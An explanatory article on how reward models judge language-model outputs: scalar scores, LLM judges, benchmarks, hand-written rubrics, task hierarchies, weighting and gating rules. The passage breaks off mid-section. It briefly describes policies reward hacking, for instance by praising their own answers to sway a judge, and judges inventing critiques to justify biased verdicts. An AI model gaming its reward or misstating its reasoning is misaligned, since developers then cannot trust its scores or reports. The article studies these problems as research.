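# Hand-designed evaluation criteria in reward models: fixed criteria and learned judgment

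## How a reward model judges, and where criteria enter

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. Most reward models score text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use the scores to train those systems or to pick the best of several answers. They need the scores because many requests to chatbots have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't check whether a condolence letter is good.

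The designers of a reward model have to decide how it will determine what makes a response good. They can set the criteria in advance, using either one list for every request, with items such as accuracy and clarity, or a hierarchy of narrower criteria for each type of task. Or they can rely on learned judgment, either by training the reward model on thousands of examples in which one response beat another or by having a language model write new criteria for each request. Working systems exist for each of these approaches and for several combinations of them.

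Training usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy, meaning the model under training, writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats with more prompts. Best-of-N sampling, the other main use of reward models, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This is less demanding than training because the reward model only has to rank a handful of finished candidates. During training, the policy changes in response to the scores, and its outputs can drift towards text unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

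### Scalar scores and written verdicts

Scores most often come from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Developers fit these to a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

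Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which comes to minimising

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

on average over all the pairs. This quantity is 0.69 when the scores are equal, shrinks towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead, and grows roughly in step with the gap when the order is wrong.

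Adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted probability that people will prefer one response to another, so a score of 4.5 means nothing on its own. The label also doesn't record why a response was preferred. If people chose it because it was plain, the model has to learn that from what the preferred responses in many pairs have in common.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to replace a language model's last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a linear layer that outputs one number. This is called a scalar reward model. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that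 gap gives the correct sentence only about a 50% chance of being preferred. A longer version of the false sentence scored highest, at 4.66. The scores alone don't show why, though Liu and colleagues attribute it to length.

A judge, by contrast, is a language model that reads the responses and writes a verdict, usually after some reasoning, and a program extracts the score or the winner from the text. It can score one response at a time or compare two. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classes judges as generative reward models and also describes hybrids. In one hybrid, the model reasons in words about a maths answer, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the word "Yes". People can read a judge's reasoning, but each verdict takes longer, and the reasoning may not be what produced the verdict. *RubricBench*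 (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that judges without explicit constraints often make up critiques to justify a biased choice.

Whether generative or scalar models are more accurate seems to depend on the task. The survey finds that generative models typically beat scalar ones with the same base model in some reasoning settings. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a scalar model with eight billion parameters ranked first at 84.1%, ahead of Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79.5% when used as a judge. On the maths questions, however, Gemini scored 89.8% and the scalar model 77.6%.

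### The four parts of a criteria-based reward

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents, which carries an unstated requirement to avoid jargon. Suppose Response A is accurate and well structured, defining a distributed ledger, then cryptographic hashes, then consensus mechanisms, each under its own heading. Response B describes a notebook that everyone in the village has a copy of, so nobody can secretly alter an old page. It uses only familiar words, but it never explains how the villagers agree on what goes on the next page. Most people who picture actual grandparents would probably choose B, though that omission is a real fault.

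A criteria-based reward breaks this decision into parts. Let $C(x)=\{c_1,\dots,c_K\}$ be the set of criteria for prompt $x$. Each criterion gets a score $s_k(x,y)$ and a weight $w_k(x)$, and an aggregation rule $A$ turns the lot into one reward:

$$r(x,y)=A\big(\{(w_k(x),\,s_k(x,y))\}_{k=1}^{K}\big)$$

The simplest $A$ is a weighted average, $\sum_k w_k s_k / \sum_k w_k$. $A$ can also be a gate, where failing one criterion cancels or caps the credit from all the others.

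People can set each of the four parts by hand, or a model can learn it. An expert may write the criteria, or a language model may generate them after reading the prompt. A designer may choose the weights, or an algorithm may fit them to preference data. The combination rule may be a hand-written formula or a small neural network.

The scores vary most. A few lines of code can check "answer without the letter u", but "suits a listener with no technical background" needs a judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), sorts rubrics (written sets of criteria) by how finely they divide the verdict. Analytic rubrics give each dimension its own graded score. Atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Holistic judgment gives a single overall verdict, and the survey counts it more as a forerunner of rubrics than as a rubric.

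Reward models can also learn to score named attributes from human ratings, but the name of a score doesn't guarantee that it measures that attribute well. Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an Nvidia model that outputs separate scores for correctness and verbosity. The correctness score should have separated right responses from wrong ones regardless of length, but it did so clearly only on safety prompts. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily, so the correctness score was partly measuring something else or not capturing correctness well enough.

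In the blockchain request, the scoring can make up for a criterion missing from the list. Suppose the list contains "clarity" but no criterion on jargon. A judge that takes clarity to mean clarity for a general educated reader will score A high, while one that takes it to mean clarity for these grandparents will score A low. Whether the missing requirement affects the score therefore depends on how the judge interprets "clarity".

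### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that determines how a learner generalises beyond its data, and no learner can do without them. Suppose that in every preference pair the better response was both more accurate and longer. The rules "prefer the more accurate response" and "prefer the longer response" would fit those data equally well. If the learner then compares a short, accurate response with a long, false one, its assumptions determine which it scores higher.

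If two responses get the same score on every criterion, they get the same reward under any weights and any aggregation rule, because the list can't express whatever separates them. If people would care about that difference, the list is what machine learning calls misspecified, meaning that nothing built from the chosen criteria can fully capture the true standard. The same restriction can also help. If a list has no criterion for length, length isn't scored directly, although the judge may still let it influence the other scores.

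A scalar model trained on preferences has no list of criteria, but its architecture still builds in the assumption that preferences form a consistent ranking. It gives each response a single number, so if labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no setting of the parameters can reproduce their choices.

Pretraining also shapes how a reward model judges. Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models, varying the base model, the preference data and the training settings. With the same combined data, a reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9% on their benchmark, and one built on the instruction-tuned version averaged 72.8%. In maths, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct reached 71.6%, while Llama-family models ten times their size reached at most 69.9%. Qwen's strength in maths had apparently carried over into the reward models' judgments.

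The preference data also affect how a reward model judges. Of two models trained from the same Llama base, one used a data mixture in which GPT-4o had chosen the winners, and it scored 75.4% on factuality and 76.2% on staying on topic. The other used a mixture that the makers of the Skywork reward models had curated from existing datasets, and it scored 62.5% and 92.3%. The mixtures also differ in prompts and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who did the labelling. It does show that two models with no stated criteria can apply quite different standards, and that their builders may discover this only by testing.

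### The range of designs

Reward models differ in how much of the standard people write down, and in when it gets settled.

| Design | Where the criteria come from | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria and weights | Designers write them, once for all prompts or once per task type | Designers set them |
| Fixed criteria, learned weights | Designers write them | An algorithm fits them to preference data |
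| Criteria learned once | A model or algorithm derives them from data, and they stay fixed afterwards | Either source |
| Per-instance criteria | A judge writes or selects them for each prompt or set of responses | Often the same judge, or equal weights |
| No stated criteria | Nobody writes any; the parameters hold the standard | None |

Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models includes examples from most of these rows. ArmoRM scores several named attributes and uses a learned component to combine the scores. Other groups build large, reusable libraries of rubrics, some from criteria written by models. TICK turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for a prompt before it critiques the responses.

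Moving down the table, a person can check less before the first response arrives. With fixed criteria and weights, someone could notice in advance that the list has no line about the audience. With per-instance criteria, they would have to read what the judge wrote for this prompt. With no stated criteria, they would have to run A against B. The rows are only partly ordered from rigid to flexible, because the last row includes both kinds of judge. A scalar model is as fixed after training as any list in the first row, except that nobody can read it. A judge that picks the better response without a rubric can adapt to the grandparents if its pretraining has given it the right tendencies.

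### What benchmark accuracy measures

Researchers do this on a large scale with benchmarks, which are collections of prompts whose better response is already known. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the reward model picks the better response.

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, from 2,985 prompts in chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing gets 50%. The overall score also includes four older preference datasets at half weight, partly because they are noisy. On some older datasets of this kind, human annotators disagree so often that no model can exceed 60 to 70% accuracy.

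RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. Most pair one correct response with three wrong ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The Ties subset instead uses prompts with several right answers, such as "name a color of the rainbow." A good model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The final score is the unweighted average of a model's scores in six domains.

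RM-Bench tests how style affects a reward model's judgment. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt, and chance accuracy is again 50%. As *AdaJudge* (2026) restates the scheme, a comparison is "Easy" when the correct response has the more elaborate style, "Normal" when the styles match, and "Hard" when the incorrect response does. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in Liu and colleagues' results, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal, and 46.6% on Hard, which is below chance. Response A's headings and technical terms have a similar appeal.

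The same Skywork model averaged 70.1% on RM-Bench and 73.1% on RewardBench 2, but these scores aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks have different chance levels. The model covered about 40% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on RM-Bench and about 64% on RewardBench 2, though the second figure is rough because Ties has a separate rule. This correction doesn't account for differences in the benchmarks' prompts and kinds of wrong answer.

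Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two ways, by having it pick the best of four responses and by having it rate responses one at a time, and reported the higher score. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties subset and sets aside 500 cases for developing its method, which leaves 1,263 test cases. It shows the judge all four responses in shuffled order and averages three runs. A fair comparison of fixed and learned criteria has to use the same protocol and ideally the same underlying judge.

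A benchmark's builders also decide which answers count as correct. For the safety prompts in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses against rubrics, then checked every example by hand. For the factuality prompts, two language models had to agree on each label. A reward model with high accuracy therefore agrees with a standard that the builders chose, using methods that overlap with the ones being tested.

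How well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness depends on how the model is used. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results in best-of-N sampling. In PPO training, the link mostly disappeared. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest scorers often failed to improve the policy because they came from a different model lineage. For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher scores went with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues claim a stronger link for RM-Bench, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.21 for RewardBench, but they used only four reward models, and the result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

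## Writing the criteria: universal lists and task hierarchies

Designers who fix the criteria in advance must name the dimensions of quality, define what each score means, decide whether different tasks need different lists, and write the judge's instructions. They do most of this before seeing the responses, so they must guess what will matter.

### Naming the dimensions

Some designers start from failures. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes how a team built a list for coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code over many steps. The team randomly sampled conversations and agent runs and asked two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, what separated the successes from the failures. Experts then merged overlapping categories, split broad ones and tightened the definitions until the list settled at 24 features. Thirteen concern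 the agent's behaviour, from skipping tests to taking risky actions without permission, and one of these is "other issues". The method assumes that later failures will resemble the sampled ones, and a list may stop changing only because no new examples are being added.

Others start from an idea of what any good answer needs. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 rate about 256,000 responses on the same four aspects, whatever the prompt:

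- Instruction-following: the response keeps to what the user asked for.
- Truthfulness: it fits the prompt and real-world knowledge, and doesn't contradict itself.
- Honesty: it reflects what the model does and doesn't know, and expresses uncertainty accordingly.
- Helpfulness: it gives a useful and correct answer.

They split the judgment to make it less ambiguous and easier to give. That reason supports using several aspects, but it would support many other lists equally well. To justify these four, they say little more than that the abilities are distinct and important.

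Cui and colleagues tested the split into aspects by training one reward model on the four aspect scores and another on GPT-4's single overall ratings, with the same additional datasets. The first agreed with human choices 71.0% of the time, averaged over four datasets, and the second 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one dataset, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. But GPT-4 rated the aspects with four responses side by side and gave overall ratings one response at a time. They acknowledge that the side-by-side view may explain the gain.

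For Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, released the same year, Wang, Dong and colleagues had human raters score responses on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers wanted separate ratings so that a reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour length. Unlike with UltraFeedback's aspects, more complexity or verbosity isn't always better, so whoever uses the scores has to decide whether high verbosity should raise or lower the reward. Nvidia kept the five attributes in HelpSteer2, the training data for the Nemotron reward model with the weak correctness score.

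The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more layered set of criteria. During training, Kimi K2, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked its own answers by comparing them in pairs against three groups of rubrics. In the core group, "clarity and relevance" favours brief answers that stay on the point and make a single clear choice when the user wants one. "Conversational fluency and engagement" favours natural dialogue, and "objective and grounded interaction" penalises flattery and commentary on the request itself. The prescriptive group bans responses from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why they are good. Moonshot's data team wrote the third group for particular kinds of instruction.

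Moonshot says the core rubrics express the values it wants its assistant to have, while the bans are meant to prevent reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without getting better. The bans make sense because an answer that advertises its own merits might sway the judge. The reason for having these three core rubrics and no others is less clear, and Moonshot itself warns that the set may favour confident-sounding answers. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a commentary, praises K2 as a demonstration of how productive rough categories can be. That may be right, but K2's quality is weak evidence for the categories because its training combined them with so much else.

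*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a universal list more directly. For every prompt, GPT-4o-mini checked whether the response was free of factual errors, fully answered the essential parts, was concise, and met the user's practical needs with actionable information. All four criteria counted equally. In medicine and science, policies trained on this reward did worse than policies trained on criteria written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attributed this to requirements and common mistakes that generic criteria miss.

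There are at least two other possible causes. Four equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts allow only five different rewards, and the training algorithm compared 16 responses to each prompt, so many must have tied. The prompt-specific criteria were also better informed, because a language model wrote them while looking at reference answers.

### Defining the levels and instructing the judge

Each named dimension still needs a description of its score levels. Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description of each score from 1 to 5 to keep its scoring consistent across responses. *LH-Bench* (2026) compares two ways of writing such descriptions for agents that turn Figma designs into code. In the older version, a language model wrote eight rubrics with levels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". In the newer one, experts wrote four rubrics whose levels depend on things a judge can check in the record,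 such as whether the agent created a particular file before it built the components. Agreement between judges rose by 0.15 on kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The LH-Bench developers credit the observable boundaries, but the author, the number of rubrics and the subject knowledge behind them also changed, so it's hard to say how much of the gain was due to the levels.

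Turning levels into numbers adds an assumption about how much each step is worth. Averaging UltraFeedback's four scores treats a step from 1 to 2 on honesty as worth the same as a step from 4 to 5 on helpfulness, though the level descriptions don't guarantee this.

The judge's instructions determine how much the list constrains the verdict. Moonshot marks some rubrics as mandatory but lets K2 weigh them against its own prior preferences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge much less freedom. The judge sees one criterion at a time and answers yes, part or no. It must ignore style and length unless the criterion mentions them, and it must not infer intent the user didn't state. For the request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents, this judge should overlook jargon in the response unless a criterion covers it.

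Strict instructions make sense if the list is complete, and loose ones if the judge can assess quality well without it. Even the strict version can produce odd scores. "Part" earns half the credit and includes responses with only minor omissions, so a small slip can lose as much credit as a half-finished attempt.

### Dividing the criteria by task

Weng and colleagues also divide prompts into six types. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, reads each prompt and assigns it exactly one type. Each type has a hand-written module of guidance, which a program inserts into a template shared by all prompts. GPT-5 reads the prompt with the completed template and writes the criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. People therefore set the upper level of the hierarchy, and a model fills in the lower level once for each prompt, before training starts.

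| Task label | What the module puts first | What it plays down |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reasoning | A correct final answer and correct key steps | Style, and credit for writing many steps |
| Explanatory reasoning | A mechanism that supports the conclusion | Narrative, and lists of terms |
| Grounded transformation (summaries, translations, rewrites) | Faithfulness to the source, with nothing invented | Originality and polish |
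| Decision support | A clear recommendation that fits the user's constraints | Generic advice |
| Creative generation | The user's explicit constraints, and events that develop and pay off | General factual checks, and checks that some element merely appears |
| General | The central request and its explicit limits | Format and keyword checks |

This design assumes that each prompt has one main purpose and that the classifier can find it. The modules' priorities conflict, so a wrong label can seriously harm the evaluation. Suppose a user pastes in meeting notes and asks for a client email based on them. Weng and colleagues list emails under creative generation and rewriting from given material under grounded transformation, and their rules favour grounded transformation here. If Qwen3-4B picks creative generation anyway, GPT-5 receives advice about dramatic progression and no instruction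 to penalise invented facts. An email that promises a delivery date that isn't in the notes might then lose no marks. GPT-5 also receives the notes and might add a faithfulness criterion without that instruction, but the wrong label is still likely to matter.

Some prompts belong to two types, such as "write a story that explains to a ten-year-old why the moon has phases". The classifier has to choose one label, and should fall back on "general" if neither purpose is clearly the main one. Suppose the response is a charming story that blames the Earth's shadow, a common mistake. In a creative rubric with illustrative weights totalling 20, one criterion of weight 2 might cover the explanation, so the story would lose 0.1 of a possible 1. In an explanatory rubric with the same total, three criteria of weight 3 each might depend on the mechanism, so the story would lose 0.45. A correct but lifeless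 lecture would lose more under the creative rubric than under the explanatory one.

Two other scores can soften such mistakes, because neither depends on the label. One comes from small programs that check explicit constraints such as word counts. The other is a global score, for which the judge rates the whole response from 0 to 10 on qualities including helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. Where there is nothing for a program to check, the reward is

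$$R=\frac{s_r+\alpha s_g}{1+\alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the rubric score and $s_g$ the global score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When ranking finished responses, Weng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so the rubric supplies half the reward. During training they lower $\alpha$ steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, roughly the length of a run. The rubric's share is two thirds by the halfway point and reaches 100% at the end. They reason that responses become alike in overall quality as training goes on, which leaves the global score with less to distinguish. For a mislabelled prompt, though, this removes the correction. Late in training, the moon story's false explanation can lower the reward only if the rubric happens to cover it.

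One mislabelled prompt among the roughly 13,000 used for training would hardly matter, but mislabelling a whole class of prompts, such as every email written from notes, could train a bad habit into the policy. Weng and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy or any results without the modules.

With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as judge, the full system scores 85.1% on RewardBench 2, against 80.0% when the same judge gives only global scores. A small policy trained on the rubric alone scored 57.9 on WritingBench, against 53.2 for one trained on the global score alone. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf Skywork scalar model scored slightly higher, at 58.7. But that policy dropped from 57.1 to 56.1 on IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions, while the rubric-trained policy rose to 64.7.

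It is unclear how much of this success comes from the task types. When another language model replaced GPT-5 as the writer of the criteria, with the modules unchanged, the rubric's accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped from 77.0% to 75.0%, and its accuracy on prompts with several right answers fell from 91.8% to 80.9%. The modules evidently leave a good deal to the model that writes the lower-level criteria.

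### One broad principle or many specific ones

A designer could also write one general principle instead of a detailed list. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at the AI company Anthropic, a language model chooses between responses by consulting written principles, and its choices replace human preference labels. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared principles aimed at particular traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from the single principle, and the resulting assistants expressed no interest in things like power. More detailed lists still gave finer control over specific harms.

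A broad principle leaves the judge to supply nearly all the content, so it ought to work better the more the judge already knows. Experiments by Weng and colleagues are consistent with this, although they concern response quality in general and weren't designed to test it. They used a broad instruction for the global score and specific criteria in the rubrics. With the weaker of two judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the specific criteria scored 72.2% on RewardBench 2 and the broad instruction scored 66.3%. With the stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the broad instruction did better, scoring 80.0% against 77.0%. GPT-5 had written the specific criteria, so the weaker judge may have benefited more from GPT-5's knowledge than from specificity. For both judges, combining the two scores worked better than using either alone (76.5% and 84.7%). Kundu and colleagues had also found a use for both kinds of principle.

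### Four kinds of error in a criteria set

A list of criteria may omit something important. Suppose a parent writes, "My daughter is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20. How can I help her?" If the criteria are accuracy, completeness and concision, a full worked solution gets top marks, though the parent probably wanted a way to help without solving it for her. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes a procedure for finding such gaps in rubrics for agents. It collects failed runs that no existing criterion caught, which it calls blind spots, and has a language model write new criteria that prioritize those runs. The procedure requires knowing which runs failed. Software tests can often identify an agent's failed runs, but they can't detect the problem with the reply to the parent.

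A criterion may be irrelevant to a prompt. Gunjal and colleagues' universal list includes a criterion for actionable information, which the answer "1989" fails when the question is "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" If every response fails the criterion, the ranking stays the same and only the gaps between rewards shrink. With four equal criteria, passing one more is worth a quarter of the reward, instead of a third without the irrelevant one. The criterion does harm when responses differ on it, because an answer padded with tips for visiting the remains might then score higher than "1989". *When the Critic Falls Behind* also flags criteria that fire on nearly every run, and the language model either writes a sharper version or ignores them.

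When two criteria overlap, one mistake may be penalized twice. A model might be asked "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk? One sentence, please," and reply "twenty minutes". The answer fails UltraFeedback's truthfulness aspect and also its helpfulness aspect, because Cui and colleagues define helpfulness to include being correct. If the four aspects were yes-or-no criteria with equal weights, the error would lose half the reward, while a correct answer that ran to a page would lose a quarter for ignoring the instruction. If factual errors should count double, the weights ought to show it. Under a rule in *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, the writer should drop a new criterion if one observable mistake would fail both it and an existing one. Chen and colleagues go further and make independence between criteria part of the definition of a rubric, which UltraFeedback's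 four aspects wouldn't strictly meet.

Finally, a criterion may change its meaning between tasks. "Accurate" means true of the world when the task is to answer a question about astronomy, but true to the source when the task is to summarise a text. UltraFeedback's truthfulness criterion requires both. If the text is a 1995 encyclopedia entry that calls Pluto the ninth planet, no summary can satisfy both without adding something the entry doesn't contain. A task hierarchy can settle the conflict, and Weng and colleagues' module for grounded transformation settles it in favour of the source. But if the user adds that the summary is for a child's school project, a short note that Pluto is no longer classed as a planet would probably be welcome, and it could count as an unsupported addition under that module.

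## Weighting and combining the verdicts

Designers who agree on every criterion and every score can still reward different responses. Suppose a judge scores the two blockchain explanations on accuracy, freedom from jargon and structure. Response A, which mentions hashes and has headings, gets 1, 0 and 1. Response B, which uses the village notebook analogy, gets 0.5 for accuracy because it never explains how the villagers agree on the next page, 1 for freedom from jargon, and 0.5 for structure because it has no headings.

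| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 5, 3 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Equal weights | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weights of 5, 3 and 2, with a gate on accuracy and jargon | 0 | 0.65 |

The first rule's narrow margin can matter as much in training as the third rule's wide one. Rubric-based training commonly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so if A and B were the whole group, a lead of 0.05 would push the policy towards A as strongly as a lead of 0.65 would push it towards B. Under equal weights, the policy would learn nothing from the pair.

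### What a weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum fixes how much one quality counts relative to another. With weights of 5 for accuracy and 3 for plain language, one mark for plain language counts as much as 0.6 of a mark for accuracy, whether the response is excellent or barely usable. In this example, A wins whenever jargon carries less than a third of the total weight, so a designer deciding whether to give it 30% or 40% is also deciding which response wins, probably without knowing it.

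Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a weighted sum "treats all gains as mutually compensatory". Letting one quality make up for another is reasonable in some cases, since most readers would forgive loose organisation in an accurate answer. It's less reasonable here, because an accurate answer is little use to grandparents who can't follow the words.

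Sums do have a statistical advantage, which Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, work out. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the error in the normalised reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

Three equal weights give an $M_{\text{eff}}$ of 3, and weights of 5, 3 and 2 give about 2.6, so the uneven weights lose little of the benefit of averaging. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the verdicts share. For example, a judge that scores confident prose too generously may do so on every criterion.

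### Gates

Yu and colleagues, who train models that answer questions about images, label each criterion essential or additional. They compute the weighted sum and multiply it by two masks:

$$\tilde r = m_{\text{content}}\; m_{\text{format}} \sum_k w_k \tilde s_k$$

The format mask is 0 if the response has a fault such as a repetition loop or mixed languages. The content mask is

$$m_{\text{content}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if at least one essential criterion has } \tilde s_k<0.5\\ 0 & \text{if at least two essential criteria have } 0.5\le \tilde s_k<1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

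A scores 0 on an essential criterion, so it receives zero overall. B scores 0.5 on one essential criterion, which the gate allows. But if B had also used one technical term and scored 0.5 for jargon, it too would have received zero, and the policy would have had no signal that B was the closer attempt.

The tilde on $\tilde s_k$ means that Yu and colleagues first stretch the scores within each group to make small differences show. If every response passes a set threshold on a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. If some pass and some fail, the scores run from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the blockchain scores unchanged, but stretching can have odd effects on the gate. A response that scores 0.92 on two essential criteria gets zero if every other response in its group scores higher on both, because each 0.92 is then the lowest score and becomes 0.5.

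Across 15 benchmarks, policies trained with this reward averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. The new reward also added finer criteria and the stretching, so the comparison can't show how much the gate contributed.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared combination rules more directly by using the same rubrics for each. One rule was a veto, one emphasized the lowest criterion score, and two were weighted sums. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

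| Policy | Veto | Minimum score | Equal weights | Weights from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.19 | 40.59 | 43.49 | 43.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.70 | 53.96 | 58.01 | 58.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.38 | 61.30 | 65.47 | 66.36 |

Both sums beat both stricter rules for every policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat, the largest policy's score fell from 63.4 before training to 57.5 after training with the veto. GPT-4o's weights did little better than equal weights, which fits an old finding that equal weights often predict about as well as carefully chosen ones. Huang and colleagues' own method, which revises the weights during training, had a higher average score than all four.

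Judging errors may explain part of this. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a good response on 5% of criteria, and its errors are independent. A gate on five essential criteria then gives zero to about 23% of faultless responses, while in an equally weighted sum of the five, each error lowers the reward by only a fifth. A gate on something a program can check, such as a repetition loop, should wrongly give zero much less often.

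### Credit that depends on another criterion

A gate on the whole reward also penalizes too broadly, since one failure often undermines only some of the other criteria. Suppose the blockchain rubric includes "says correctly how participants agree on new entries" and "illustrates that process with an everyday comparison". A response says that the village elder decides what goes on each page. The comparison is vivid but wrong, because blockchains are mostly meant to work without a central authority. A judge that looks at one criterion at a time could fairly give 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. A weighted sum then gives the response almost full credit on the second criterion, even though the comparison illustrates the process incorrectly.

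Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, name the problem in their title and point out that it affects penalties too. A medical rubric may deduct marks for a missing caveat when the response gave no medical advice that needed one. Their method, GEAR, starts with a graph for each rubric, drawn up before training, that links each criterion to the criteria it depends on. Let $p_i$ be the judge's score for criterion $i$, read as the probability that the response satisfies it. GEAR replaces it with

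$$\hat q_i = p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails. The share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when criterion $i$ doesn't apply at all unless $j$ holds. The reward is then the usual weighted sum with $\hat q_i$ in place of $p_i$.

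If a correct account is a strong prerequisite for the comparison, the elder's 0.9 shrinks to $0.9\times(0.1+0.9\times0.2)$, or about 0.25. With a weak prerequisite, it would be 0.58. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 restores the plain sum.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies, with three runs for each method, and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. GEAR raised the average from 66.4 to 72.6 for one policy and from 66.6 to 73.9 for the other. A hard version, which removes all credit for a criterion when a prerequisite fails, scored only 64.0 and 64.1. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' results, though the hard rule here removes only the dependent credit, not the whole reward.

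The particular links in the graph seem to matter. When Lv and colleagues rewired it at random, the medical score fell from 62.9 to 55.8, below the 56.7 of the plain sum. But they got more than half of GEAR's improvement with just a plain sum, by writing each condition into the text of the dependent criterion. This raised the average over both policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

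GEAR also removes some credit that a response deserves. In an automatic test, it cut false credit and false penalties by 96.5%. But where the judge's scores supported both a criterion and its prerequisite, GEAR kept only 27% of the dependent criterion's score on average. On 300 cases that people had labelled, it cut false credit and penalties by 88% but kept 65% of the legitimate score. Two annotators accepted 91.7% of a sample of 180 links, though they didn't look for links missing from the graphs.

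### Fitting the weights to preferences

All these rules need someone to set the weights. In 2023 and 2024, two groups kept the criteria fixed but learned the weights from preference pairs.

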